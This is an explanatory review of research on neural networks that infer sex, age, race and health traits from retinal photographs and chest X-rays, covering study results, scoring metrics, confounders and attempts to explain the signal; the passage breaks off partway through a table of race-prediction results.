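# Inferring sex, age, race and health from images by machine: evidence, mechanisms, harms and limits

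## What does it mean for a machine to read a hidden attribute?

Attribute inference is the prediction of a fact about a person from an image made for another purpose. For example, a doctor photographs a retina to look for eye disease, or X-rays a chest to look for pneumonia, and a neural network then predicts the patient's sex, age, recorded race or smoking status from the same image. Human viewers can also see some of these attributes. Hidden attributes are those that trained specialists identify no better than chance or never knew the image contained. Attribute inference matters in medicine because a diagnostic model that picks up race or sex might serve some patients worse than others. It matters for privacy because an image may reveal more than its subject agreed to share.

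Sex is a clear example of a hidden attribute in fundus photographs. These are colour photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, that show its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of these photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and asked them to pick the man's. They got 51.6% right, where guessing would get 50%. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal images got 52.0%. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, had already trained a network that would pick the man's photograph from such a pair about 97% of the time.

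The network used the same kind of photograph that eye doctors look at all day, but unlike the doctors, it learned from an enormous number of them labelled with the answer.

### Training, fine-tuning and probing

A neural network turns the pixel values of an image into a prediction through a long chain of arithmetic. The result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, about 22 million of them in the network that Poplin and colleagues used. The parameters start at random values. During training, the software feeds in an image, compares the prediction with the known label, and nudges the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeated this for nearly 1.8 million photographs from 284,335 patients. No one programs the network to measure a vessel or examine the optic disc. To keep it from memorising its examples, the researchers tracked its performance on a separate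 set of images and ended the training when that performance stopped improving.

Most hospitals have far fewer than 1.8 million images, so most researchers start with a network that someone else has trained and adapt it, which is called fine-tuning. Delavari and colleagues had 3,306 training images. They took a network that had learned to sort everyday photographs into 1,000 categories and replaced its last layer with a new one that had two outputs, male and female. For the first two passes through the data, they froze everything except the new layer, because its random early errors would otherwise have disrupted what the rest of the network had learned. Then they unfroze the whole network and trained it for another 100 passes. It performed far worse than the Google network, but clearly better than guessing.

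They also ran a useful control, training the same network on the same photographs with the sex labels shuffled. That version did no better than chance, so the procedure was not producing good scores out of nothing. (It could still have picked up some other difference between the men and women in the data, a problem that comes up again below.)

To probe a trained model, researchers freeze it, collect the numbers that its inner layers produce for each image, and train a small classifier to predict the attribute from those numbers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, did this with CheXzero, a chest X-ray model whose developers had given it no labels for sex, age or race. A simple probe on its next-to-last layer recovered sex and age well, and race moderately well. A model encodes an attribute when its internal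 features contain information about it, whether or not the model uses that information to make a diagnosis.

Researchers can train a network directly on the attribute to learn what information the image holds about it, or use a probe to learn what an existing model has kept. A low probe score is weak evidence that the model has kept nothing. Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024), in *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, tried several simple probes on the same features from one frozen model of chest CT scans. For picking out Black patients, the worst probe scored 0.65 and the best 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

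### What the labels record

A network learns to reproduce its labels, so any claim that it can predict an attribute means only that it can predict the value recorded in a database.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, describe their target as "reported sex". In a later study of diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) note that their dataset had a single field with two possible values. The differences their network found might come from hormones or anatomy, or from factors associated with gender, such as access to healthcare or habits, and these explanations can't be separated using the data. The field also doesn't record gender identity separately, so a model that predicts the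 field well is not evidence that gender identity is visible in the eye.

The standard label for race is self-reported race, the category that a patient states or a record holds. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, define race as a social, political and legal construct and distinguish it from genetic ancestry, noting that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. They used only the categories Asian, Black and White. They left out Hispanic patients because datasets recorded that group in different ways, and Native American patients because there were too few. A network that scores well on this task can predict which of these categories was recorded for a patient, but this does not show that the categories are biological. The network might be responding to bodies, to living conditions, or to how hospitals take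 pictures.

Age is mostly straightforward, though the records can be imprecise. For one of their two datasets, Poplin and colleagues had only the year of birth, so the "true" ages could be off by some months. "Biological age", meaning how worn a body is for its years, is a bigger problem because, unlike calendar age, it has no recorded right answer. Some researchers take the gap between a network's estimate and the calendar age as a sign of fast or slow ageing, but the gap might just be the network's error. To tell which, they need outside evidence, such as whether people whose retinas look old for their age fall ill sooner.

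### Three meanings of "humans cannot see it"

Sometimes an attribute is called hidden only because nobody had looked for it. Poplin and colleagues described the traits they predicted as ones "not previously thought to be present or quantifiable" in retinal images, which describes the literature rather than what people can see. Ophthalmologists have no reason to guess a patient's sex from the retina, because they meet the patient. When researchers looked, they found differences that a person can measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a study of schoolchildren, cites earlier work in which ordinary statistics on vessel angles, disc shape and colour distinguished young men's eyes from young women's with a score of about 0.78. Similarly, Gichoya and colleagues report a "widely held, but tacit" belief among radiologists, not an experimental finding, that reading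 race from a scan is almost impossible.

A much stronger claim is that experts tried and scored at chance, and the retinal pair test supports it. Given the spread of scores among the 26 ophthalmologists, their true average was probably between 49% and 54%, so as a group they could do little better than guessing, if at all.

But people can improve quickly with training. After the first test, Delavari and colleagues spent about 15 minutes teaching their volunteers features they had identified with the network's help, such as the darker ring around the optic disc in men. The ophthalmologists rose to 65.9% and the novices to 66.2%. The paper compares this to sexing day-old chicks, which supposedly takes years to master. The hard part is finding the feature to look for, and once somebody explains it, beginners catch up with the professionals. Two-thirds is still far below the best networks' 97%,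 so those networks must be using a good deal of information that nobody has yet described.

In other cases experts can see the attribute but judge it less accurately than the machine. Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists, each with over ten years in chest imaging, to judge sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. They did fairly well on sex, much less well on age, and barely better than guessing on race. Sex on a chest X-ray is therefore not a hidden attribute, but race nearly is. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which had learned from labelled examples, while the researchers deliberately gave the radiologists no practice.

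### How researchers score the predictions

The usual measure for yes-or-no attributes is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The network gives every image a score, and the AUC is the chance that a random person who has the attribute gets a higher score than a random person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1.0. The ophthalmologists' test also compared one man with one woman, so their 51.6% amounts to an AUC of about 0.52. The fine-tuned network of Delavari and colleagues reached 0.73 on test photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on a public collection, which is roughly what their volunteers achieved after training.

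For age, researchers report the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and the true value. How good a given error is depends on how varied the ages were. Poplin and colleagues' retinal network had an error of 3.26 years in a population where always guessing the average age would have missed by 7.06, so it cut the error by more than half. Zheng and colleagues' chest CT probe had a slightly lower error, 3.1 years, but its patients were all between 55 and 74. Always guessing their average age would have missed by only about 4 years, so the probe cut the error by about a quarter.

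When there are several categories, some papers use Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Poplin and colleagues report a kappa of 0.60 for their network's predictions of ethnicity among participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, about 90% of whom were White. A program that always answered "White" would be right about 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero. If the network assigned labels in their true proportions, a kappa of 0.60 would correspond to about 93% raw agreement. Reporting only that 93% would make the network seem much better than it is, but judging it only by its small gain over the 90% would make it seem nearly useless.

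All of these numbers can overstate a model's performance if the test images come from the same place as the training images. External validation means testing on data from a different hospital or population. The retinal model of Korot and colleagues was right about sex 86.5% of the time on data from the same source as its training images and 78.6% on outside data, according to a review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*.

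A confounder is a characteristic that is correlated with the attribute in a particular dataset. If most of the Black patients in a training set are women, a network could score well on "race" by detecting sex. In *Deep Learning Discovery of Demographic Biomarkers in Echocardiography*, Duffy, Cheng and Ouyang (2022) moved the AUC for race anywhere from 0.57 to 0.84 by changing the mix of men and women in their heart-ultrasound training data. Changing the racial mix hardly affected the model for sex, whose AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83. One remedy is to match the groups before training, but this shrinks the dataset. In their diabetic eye study, Delavari and colleagues matched men and women on age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease and kept only good-quality images, which left them with 2,967 of 9,944 photographs.

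A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model was meant to learn. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, found that networks easily detect pacemakers. If most heart-failure patients in a training set have one, a network can appear to diagnose heart failure when it is only detecting the device. Age, sex and race can act as shortcuts in the same way, so attribute inference can affect patient safety. Doctors worry most about underdiagnosis, where a model labels a sick patient healthy. Yang and colleagues measure it as the share of sick patients that the model misses, and compare that share between groups.

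### From a good score to a wrong answer

An AUC describes how well a model ranks people. Anyone who wants to act on a prediction needs to know how often the model's positive predictions are correct. Getting from the AUC to that figure takes a little arithmetic.

Suppose that the scores of people with the attribute follow a bell curve, that the scores of everyone else follow a second bell curve of the same width, and that the two averages lie *d* standard deviations apart. Then

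AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Now put the threshold halfway between the two averages and flag everyone above it. The sensitivity (the share of people with the attribute whom the model flags) and the specificity (the share of people without it whom the model leaves alone) are then equal:

sensitivity = specificity = Φ(d/2)

The AUC of 0.97 for predicting sex from retinal images corresponds to d ≈ 2.66 and to a sensitivity and specificity of about 91%. Poplin and colleagues got an AUC of 0.71 for current smoking, which corresponds to d ≈ 0.78 and to a sensitivity and specificity of only about 65%.

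The table shows results for a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the attribute. It compares the midpoint threshold with a stricter one that flags only 1% of the people without the attribute.

| AUC | Threshold | Correct flags (of 100) | False flags (of 900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | midpoint | 91 | 83 | 52% |
| 0.97 | strict | 63 | 9 | 88% |
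| 0.71 | midpoint | 65 | 313 | 17% |
| 0.71 | strict | 6 | 9 | 41% |

At the midpoint, even the 0.97 model is wrong about nearly half the people it flags, because people without the attribute outnumber those with it nine to one. This problem doesn't arise for sex, since men and women are about equally common, and a flag from the same model would be right about nine times in ten. It does arise for smoking. About 10% of the UK Biobank participants smoked, so the 17% row is close to the real situation. A stricter threshold makes a flag more likely to be right, but it misses 94 of the 100 smokers.

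The same thing happens in real data, where scores do not follow neat bell curves. In the chest CT study, Zheng and colleagues' best probe had an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, which most readers would call good. But about 94% of the patients were White, and when the probe had to give each person a single label, it labelled only 18% of the Black patients correctly. Another probe had an AUC of 0.77 and labelled none of the Black patients correctly.

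Whether a result is strong therefore depends on who is using it. A researcher comparing thousands of smokers with thousands of non-smokers would find a clear difference between the groups' average scores from the 0.71 model, and could learn something from it about how smoking affects the eye. An insurer that used the midpoint threshold to decide which customers smoke would be wrong about roughly five out of every six people it flagged.

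## What does a photograph of the retina reveal about sex, age and health?

The retina is the only tissue in which a doctor can see nerves and blood vessels together without surgery, and high blood pressure and diabetes both leave marks there. Poplin and colleagues, a team at Google, wanted to know whether a photograph of the retina could help estimate a person's risk of heart disease. Doctors usually calculate that risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, weight and blood tests, but some of these are often missing. In one American registry, fewer than 30% of patients had all the data needed. The team tried to predict sex because the risk calculators use it.

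The photographs came from UK Biobank and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. UK Biobank photographed mostly White volunteers aged 40 to 69 with a single model of camera. EyePACS collected pictures from more than 300 clinics with a variety of cameras, and most of its patients were Hispanic. The team tested its networks on 12,026 UK Biobank participants and 999 EyePACS patients who were not in the training data. Neither test counts as external validation, because both groups came from the same sources as the training images, although the abstract calls them "two independent datasets". The team posted the results in 2017, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published them in 2018.

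| Attribute | Test group | Network | Guessing | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | UK Biobank | 0.97 | 0.50 | – |
| Sex (AUC) | EyePACS | 0.97 | 0.50 | – |
| Age (average error, years) | UK Biobank | 3.26 | 7.06 | 0.74 |
| Age (average error, years) | EyePACS | 3.42 | 8.48 | 0.82 |
| Current smoking (AUC) | UK Biobank | 0.71 | 0.50 | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (average error, mmHg) | UK Biobank | 11.35 | 14.57 | 0.36 |
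| Diastolic blood pressure (average error, mmHg) | UK Biobank | 6.42 | 7.83 | 0.32 |
| Body mass index (average error) | UK Biobank | 3.29 | 3.62 | 0.13 |
| HbA1c, a blood sugar measure (average error, percentage points) | EyePACS | 1.39 | 1.67 | 0.09 |
| Ethnicity (kappa) | UK Biobank | 0.60 | 0 | – |
| Ethnicity (kappa) | EyePACS | 0.75 | 0 | – |

R² is the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for. It is 0 for a program that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for a program whose predictions are all exactly right.

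The network predicted sex and age much better than the other traits. For blood pressure it cut the error by about a fifth, but its systolic predictions stopped rising at around 150 mmHg, so it underestimated the most dangerous pressures. For body mass index and blood sugar it hardly beat guessing. Its predictions of HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, were within 1.39% according to the abstract, but giving every patient the average would be within 1.67%. The ethnicity score was higher for EyePACS, but those patients attended hundreds of clinics with different cameras, so a network might have scored higher by recognising the equipment.

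The team also trained a network to predict who would have a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within five years. It scored 0.70, compared with 0.66 for age alone and 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Adding the photograph to age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and body mass index raised the score from 0.72 to 0.73, and adding it to SCORE made no difference. Only 105 people in the test group had an event, so all these differences are within the margin of error. A photograph might be a useful substitute for missing measurements, but these results give little reason to think it adds much when the measurements are available.

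### Did other teams get the same result?

The result was hard to check at first. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) complained that nobody had replicated it and that Google had not shared its network. Ophthalmologists were speculating about what the network had detected, and one suggestion, not entirely serious, was traces of mascara. Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs, and it identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time.

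Korot and colleagues did better, with an AUC of 0.93, although the clinicians who built their model wrote no code. They used a Google service that chooses and tunes a network automatically. The model's accuracy dropped from 86.5% on UK Biobank to 78.6% on photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and eye disease seems to explain most of the drop. About 43% of the Moorfields photographs showed disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that provides sharp vision. The model was right on 69.4% of those and on 85.4% of the rest, almost matching its UK Biobank accuracy. The patients' ages did not account for the difference.

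The Moorfields test was a fairly easy external validation. It used only 252 photographs, from the same country and the same make of camera, and because both datasets were anonymous, some people might have been in both. The same service failed to predict age, partly because it could handle only age brackets, and it reached just 0.64 for smoking.

*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) was a harder test, because it used 135,667 photographs from a university eye clinic in Bern and kept blurred images, badly framed images and every kind of disease. The AUC for sex was 0.80, well below Google's. The average error for age was 6.3 years, against Google's 3.26, but comparing the two directly is misleading because the Bern patients' ages varied far more. Always guessing the average age in Bern would have missed by something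 like 17 years. Relative to guessing, the Bern network did at least as well on age as Google's.

Optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to scan the retina in cross-section, worked better in the same clinic. Munk and colleagues used full stacks of these scans, which form a three-dimensional picture, to predict sex with an AUC of 0.90 and age with an error of 4.5 years. The AUC for sex rose to 0.95 when every slice in the stack was healthy. Maps of what the network relied on highlighted the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, and the predictions were often wrong in eyes where disease had damaged that layer.

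*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model could predict sex from retinal photographs of Malay, Chinese and Indian adults in Singapore. The AUC was 0.87 for single photographs and 0.94 when all of a person's photographs were combined. It was lower for people over 65 than for younger people (0.90 against 0.96). On photographs centred on the optic disc, it was also lower for Indian participants than for the other two groups (0.88 against 0.91). A third of the examinations in the training set were of Indian participants, so the usual explanation for such a gap, that the training data contained too few people from the group, does not seem to apply.

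So the sex signal is real, and it isn't peculiar to one camera, country or ethnic group. But the 0.97 was measured on mostly well-framed photographs from the same sources as the training set. On unselected photographs from an eye hospital, a network would probably score closer to 0.80.

### How many photographs does it take?

Small studies do much worse. Delavari and colleagues, who studied diabetic eyes, compare their results with earlier ones, including two from a 2022 study by Berk and colleagues. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) is a study from Qatar of much higher quality, though not among the largest, with 3,000 participants and four photographs of each. The table lists these alongside the larger studies.

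| Study | Training photographs | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Betzler and colleagues | 137,511 | 0.87 |
| Munk and colleagues | 102,720 | 0.80 |
| Gerrits and colleagues | under 12,000 | 0.96 |
| Delavari and colleagues, healthy eyes | 3,306 | 0.66 and 0.73 |
| Berk and colleagues, first dataset | 2,170 | 0.60 |
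| Delavari and colleagues, diabetic eyes | 2,071 | 0.72 and 0.75 |
| Berk and colleagues, second dataset | 1,746 | 0.71 |

(The 0.75 for diabetic eyes came from a network that had already learned to tell sex from healthy eyes, so it had seen more than 2,071 photographs.)

In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, an early version of their first study, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) plotted the scores then available and found that they rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images, so each tenfold increase in data added about the same amount. Going from Berk and colleagues' 1,746 photographs to Google's 1.8 million takes three tenfold steps, which added about 0.09 each on average. The last step, from Korot and colleagues to Google, added only 0.04, as one would expect because the AUC cannot go above 1.

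The Qatari study doesn't fit this pattern. With fewer than 12,000 photographs, it reached 0.96 from a single image and 0.97 from the average of the predictions for a person's four images. Gerrits and colleagues attribute this partly to starting from an already trained network, but most of the small studies did that too. A better explanation is probably that all the photographs came from one camera in one place, with a small staff and a fairly uniform population, so the network had less irrelevant variation to learn to ignore. For the same reason, it may do badly elsewhere, and Gerrits and colleagues expect it to carry over to other populations less well than Google's.

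### Where in the eye is the signal?

To find out how a network tells men's eyes from women's, researchers usually start with a saliency map (also called an attention map or heat map), which colours the parts of an image that most affected the prediction.

Poplin and colleagues made 100 such maps for each attribute and asked three ophthalmologists, who didn't know which attribute each map was for, to record what the maps highlighted. For age, 95% of the maps highlighted blood vessels. For sex, 78% highlighted the optic disc and 71% the vessels. For body mass index, 99% were diffuse, highlighting no particular structure. This fits with the network barely being able to predict body mass index.

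These maps have serious limits. The team produced them with separate networks, which were smaller and weaker than those that achieved the main reported scores and may have relied on different features. The tally had columns for vessels, optic disc and "nonspecific features" but none for the macula, the central area around the fovea, although Korot and colleagues note that Google's ophthalmologists repeatedly reported the macula for sex. The maps also show only location. If a map highlights the optic disc, the network could be using the disc's size, shape, colour or edge, or the vessels that cross it.

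A more direct method is to hide part of the image and see whether the prediction changes. Dieck and colleagues slid a grey square across 120 photographs. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the prediction in 80% of them, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half. In 2021, Ilanchezian and colleagues used a BagNet, a network that scores many small patches of the image separately and then adds up the scores. A map of these scores therefore shows the calculation directly, with no need to reconstruct it afterwards. According to Delavari and colleagues, most of the BagNet's evidence for "male" came from the optic disc and most of its evidence for "female" came from the macula, but its developers could not identify the features.

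The optic disc matters most for predicting sex, but other parts of the retina carry some information. Munk and colleagues sorted a random sample of their network's predictions by hand. The network got 145 right and 61 wrong when the disc and macula were visible, and 25 right and 29 wrong when they were not. The team concluded that sex prediction needs those structures. But 54 photographs are too few to rule out a weak signal, and Betzler and colleagues found one when their network scored 0.69 on 649 photographs of the outer retina without the optic disc.

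Takehiro Yamashita's team at Kagoshima University in Japan measures known features of the retina and combines them using ordinary statistics rather than deep learning. This method gave the score of 0.78 in young adults. Women's retinas had more green and blue, a more oval optic disc, and an upper artery closer to the fovea. The most interesting evidence about causes comes from children. For *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, the team photographed the same 109 schoolchildren every year and took 54 measurements from each picture. The AUC for sex was 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5.

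The study is small, and the dip below 0.5 gives an idea of how noisy its results are. But the children attended the same school and the team examined them at the same time each year, so a quirk of the photography seems unlikely to separate boys from girls at eleven but not at nine. Puberty is the obvious candidate, and it would make at least part of the signal biological.

Dieck and colleagues tested a genetic explanation. In women, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes roughly at random, which might leave a patchy pattern in the retina that men lack. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so they would not have the pattern. The network labelled 33 of 36 photographs of their retinas as female, so the team dropped the idea.

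### From a heat map to a measured difference

Delavari and colleagues developed a way to get from "somewhere around the optic disc" to a measurable feature. They took ideas from the network, then tested them on photographs it had never been given.

The researchers first trained a network to tell sex from photographs of healthy eyes. They left out diseased eyes because some eye diseases are more common in one sex, so the network could have used signs of disease to guess sex. They also mirrored every right eye to look like a left one, since the difference between left and right has nothing to do with sex.

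The team next looked for clues to sex in the photographs, using saliency maps and software that gradually alters a photograph until the network rates it as strongly male or strongly female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like vessels. The optic disc became sharper in the "male" versions and fainter in the "female" ones. From these pictures the team wrote down 14 specific guesses, such as that men have more vessel branches, a larger disc and a darker ring around the disc.

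In the third step, the team quickly screened the 14 guesses on 100 new photographs, half of them from men. They outlined each optic disc, used another network to trace the vessels, counted the branches and junctions, and corrected for differences in zoom. Nine guesses passed.

In the last step, which used 400 more photographs and this time corrected for the number of tests, five of those nine differences remained statistically significant. Men had more vessel junctions, more branches, greater total vessel length, more vessel cover in the upper outer quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the disc.

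The differences shrank a great deal between the third and fourth steps. As before, *d* is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Feature | *d* on 100 photographs | *d* on 400 photographs | Held up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Number of vessel junctions | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| Vessel cover, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
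| Brightness of ring around disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
| Area of optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
| Size of vessel-free zone at fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | no |

This is to be expected, because with 50 eyes of each sex, a measured difference had to be at least a third of a standard deviation to pass the screening. A true difference of 0.25 standard deviations could therefore pass only if chance had exaggerated it. Researchers who stopped after the first 100 photographs would have reported a huge sex difference in vessel branching that doesn't exist. Yamashita's team has no such second test of its adult results, and Delavari and colleagues point out that it compared about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of comparisons.

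Even the five guesses that passed the threshold are somewhat uncertain. Two of them only just passed. The 400 photographs came from 297 people, so some people contributed both eyes, which are not really independent evidence. The guesses were also based on a weak network, with an AUC of about 0.7, so the features may have little to do with how Google's network reaches 0.97.

There is a simple way to see how much is still unexplained. A single feature with a *d* of 0.25 gives an AUC of about 0.57. If several features are independent of each other, their combined *d* is

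d = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

The five verified features give a combined *d* of 0.55, or an AUC of 0.65. These figures are optimistic because three of the features (branches, junctions and total length) measure the same vessels. Google's AUC of 0.97 requires a *d* of about 2.66, which would take more than a hundred independent features of 0.25 each. Either the network combines a very large number of small differences, or there are larger ones that nobody has found. Yamashita's team leans towards the first explanation because its score came from combining dozens of measurements whose values overlapped heavily between boys and girls. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a study from the Japanese island of Kumejima, still described the features behind sex prediction as elusive.

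In 2025, Delavari and colleagues used saliency maps to study diabetic eyes. The maps highlighted the macula in women and the disc and large vessels in men, whereas in healthy eyes the maps had highlighted similar areas for both sexes. Delavari and colleagues suggest that diabetes may damage women's and men's eyes in different places, with women more prone to swelling of the macula and men to abnormal new vessels. They present this as a hypothesis, and it remains one for now, because the pattern may come from sex alone. In a study unrelated to diabetes, the BagNet split the evidence between disc and macula in much the same way.

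### Is the signal invisible to people?

The lesson that raised the 26 ophthalmologists' accuracy from chance to 65.9% was a short presentation on the verified features and 50 practice pairs, with the correct answer shown after each. During practice, the ophthalmologists averaged 74% and the novices 80%. Both groups fell to about 66% in the final test, which gave no feedback.

An earlier, similar attempt by Dieck and colleagues was much less successful. Their online quiz taught people to look at the angle between certain vessels near the optic disc, gave them 50 practice photographs and then tested them on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54% correct, though a few reached about 70%. The ophthalmologists among them did no better than the others.

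Choosing the man's photograph from a pair is easier than judging one photograph alone, and 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs. This explains only part of the gap between the two studies. The vessel angle may be a weaker cue than the darker ring, or volunteers in a laboratory may try harder than people doing an online quiz. The 66% is one result from one group, and the only comparable attempt got a much lower score.

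The volunteers' score is also slightly higher than the five features alone would allow. If those features together give an AUC of at most 0.65, people using only them should have scored below 65% on pairs. The volunteers may have learned something else from the practice pairs, without necessarily being able to say what it was.

People can learn to see some of the sex differences in retinal photographs, but the rest may stay hidden even from a trained eye. If the network does add up a hundred faint differences, showing a doctor each of them would not help much, because nobody can weigh a hundred slightly unusual measurements by eye.

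### Predicting one thing by way of another

A network that can predict age and sex can also predict anything correlated with them. Testosterone is the clearest example, because men have far more of it than women. A network could identify an eye as male, predict the average male level, and score well even if the image contained no information about that man's own hormones. Statisticians call this mediation, because the network predicts testosterone by way of sex.

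Gerrits and colleagues tested for this by training new networks on women only and on men only. Recognising sex is useless within one sex, so a network that depended on it should fail. These networks had less data to learn from, so for a fair comparison the team also trained one on a random half of everybody. The table gives the R² for each network.

| Attribute | Everyone | Random half | Women only | Men only |
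|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| HbA1c (blood sugar) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Relative fat mass | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Testosterone | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When men and women were analysed separately, the network could barely predict testosterone, which shows that it had been relying on sex. A simple formula using only age and sex predicted testosterone better than the network did. Age prediction hardly changed, so it does not depend on sex. Body fat prediction depended mostly on sex, and its accuracy fell more among men than among women.

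The evidence is stronger for blood pressure and blood sugar, which the network also predicted better than the simple formula did. Gerrits and colleagues conclude that the retina contains separate information about them. That seems right, but the network probably predicts blood pressure partly by detecting age. The team couldn't retrain the network for each age, so they split the test results into four age groups. The R² for systolic pressure was between 0.23 and 0.30 in the three younger groups but only 0.04 in people over 50. For blood sugar in people under 30, it was negative, meaning that the network did worse than predicting the average for everyone. Each group had only 130 to 163 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

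The team did not run this check on smoking, because it retested only yes-or-no attributes with an AUC above 0.80 and smoking scored 0.78. Results for smoking range from 0.64, reported by Korot and colleagues, to 0.86, from an Australian screening programme that Gerrits and colleagues cite. In a population where men smoke much more than women, a network could predict smoking fairly well just by recognising sex. Researchers who claim that smoking leaves a readable mark on the retina should therefore report scores for men and women separately.

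### Does an old-looking retina mean poor health?

Some researchers hope to use errors in age prediction to measure biological age. The error, called the retinal age gap, is the network's estimate minus the person's calendar age, so a 60-year-old whose retina looks 65 has a gap of +5 years.

The idea is reasonable, since the age maps mostly highlighted blood vessels, which deteriorate with age and disease. But a better network makes smaller errors, and a perfect one would give everyone a gap of zero, which would be useless for assessing health. So the gap is useful only if the remaining errors reflect something about the person rather than the photograph.

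Some gaps between estimated and actual age clearly reflect the photograph. When Gerrits and colleagues averaged the estimates from four pictures of the same person, the typical error fell from 3.21 to 2.78 years. The person's rate of ageing was the same in all four pictures, so the error that averaging removed was noise. Eye disease also affects the estimates. In the Bern OCT scans, Munk and colleagues found an average error of 5.2 years for healthy scans and 7.6 years for scans with geographic atrophy, an advanced form of macular degeneration. A large gap could therefore reflect a damaged retina in an otherwise healthy person.

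There is also a purely statistical trap. When a network is unsure, it can reduce its errors by shading its estimates towards the average age of the people it learned from. Older people then look young for their age, and younger people look old. For a network that minimises its squared error, the typical gap at a given age is roughly

gap ≈ −(1 − R²) × (age − average age)

Poplin and colleagues report an R² of 0.74 for UK Biobank, where the average age was about 57. At that R², a typical 67-year-old would get a gap of −2.6 years between predicted and actual age, and a typical 47-year-old a gap of +2.6. Neither gap has anything to do with health. Because older people fall ill more often, a careless researcher could even find that people whose retinas look young for their age have more heart attacks. Researchers have to compare people of the same age or first subtract the gap expected at each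 age.

Google trained a network to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years directly from retinal photographs, which should work better than using the gap between a person's predicted and actual age. The network scored 0.70, against 0.66 for actual age alone, with wide margins of error on both, and it added almost nothing once the researchers knew the person's blood pressure, weight and smoking habits. A retinal age gap would have to do better than that among people of the same age to be more useful to a doctor than a blood pressure reading.

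## How well can a network tell a patient's race from an X-ray or scan?

Google's retinal network predicted ethnicity only moderately well. Networks trained on chest X-rays predict race much better, and most of the evidence comes from one large American study by Gichoya and colleagues. Researchers already knew that some diagnostic models made more mistakes on X-rays of Black patients, and Gichoya's team suspected that the models might be detecting race. The team posted the study as a preprint, *Reading Race*, in 2021, with names listed alphabetically (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues), and *The Lancet Digital Health* published a revised version in 2022.

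The team collected about 680,000 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The Boston and Stanford collections, called MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, are public, and many other studies use them.

| Hospital | Patients | Black | Asian | White | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 53,073 | 16.9% | 3.6% | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| Stanford, California | 65,400 | 4.8% | 10.8% | 56.2% | 28.2% |
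| Emory, Atlanta | 90,518 | 46.8% | 3.6% | 42.1% | 7.5% |

For each hospital, the team fine-tuned a network to classify patients as Asian, Black or White. They tested it on other patients from the same hospital, then on patients from the other two hospitals. Each AUC measures how well the network separates one group from the other two combined.

| Trained in | Tested in | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
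| Boston | Boston | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Stanford | Stanford | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Emory | Emory | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Boston | Stanford | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Boston | Emory | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Stanford | Boston | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
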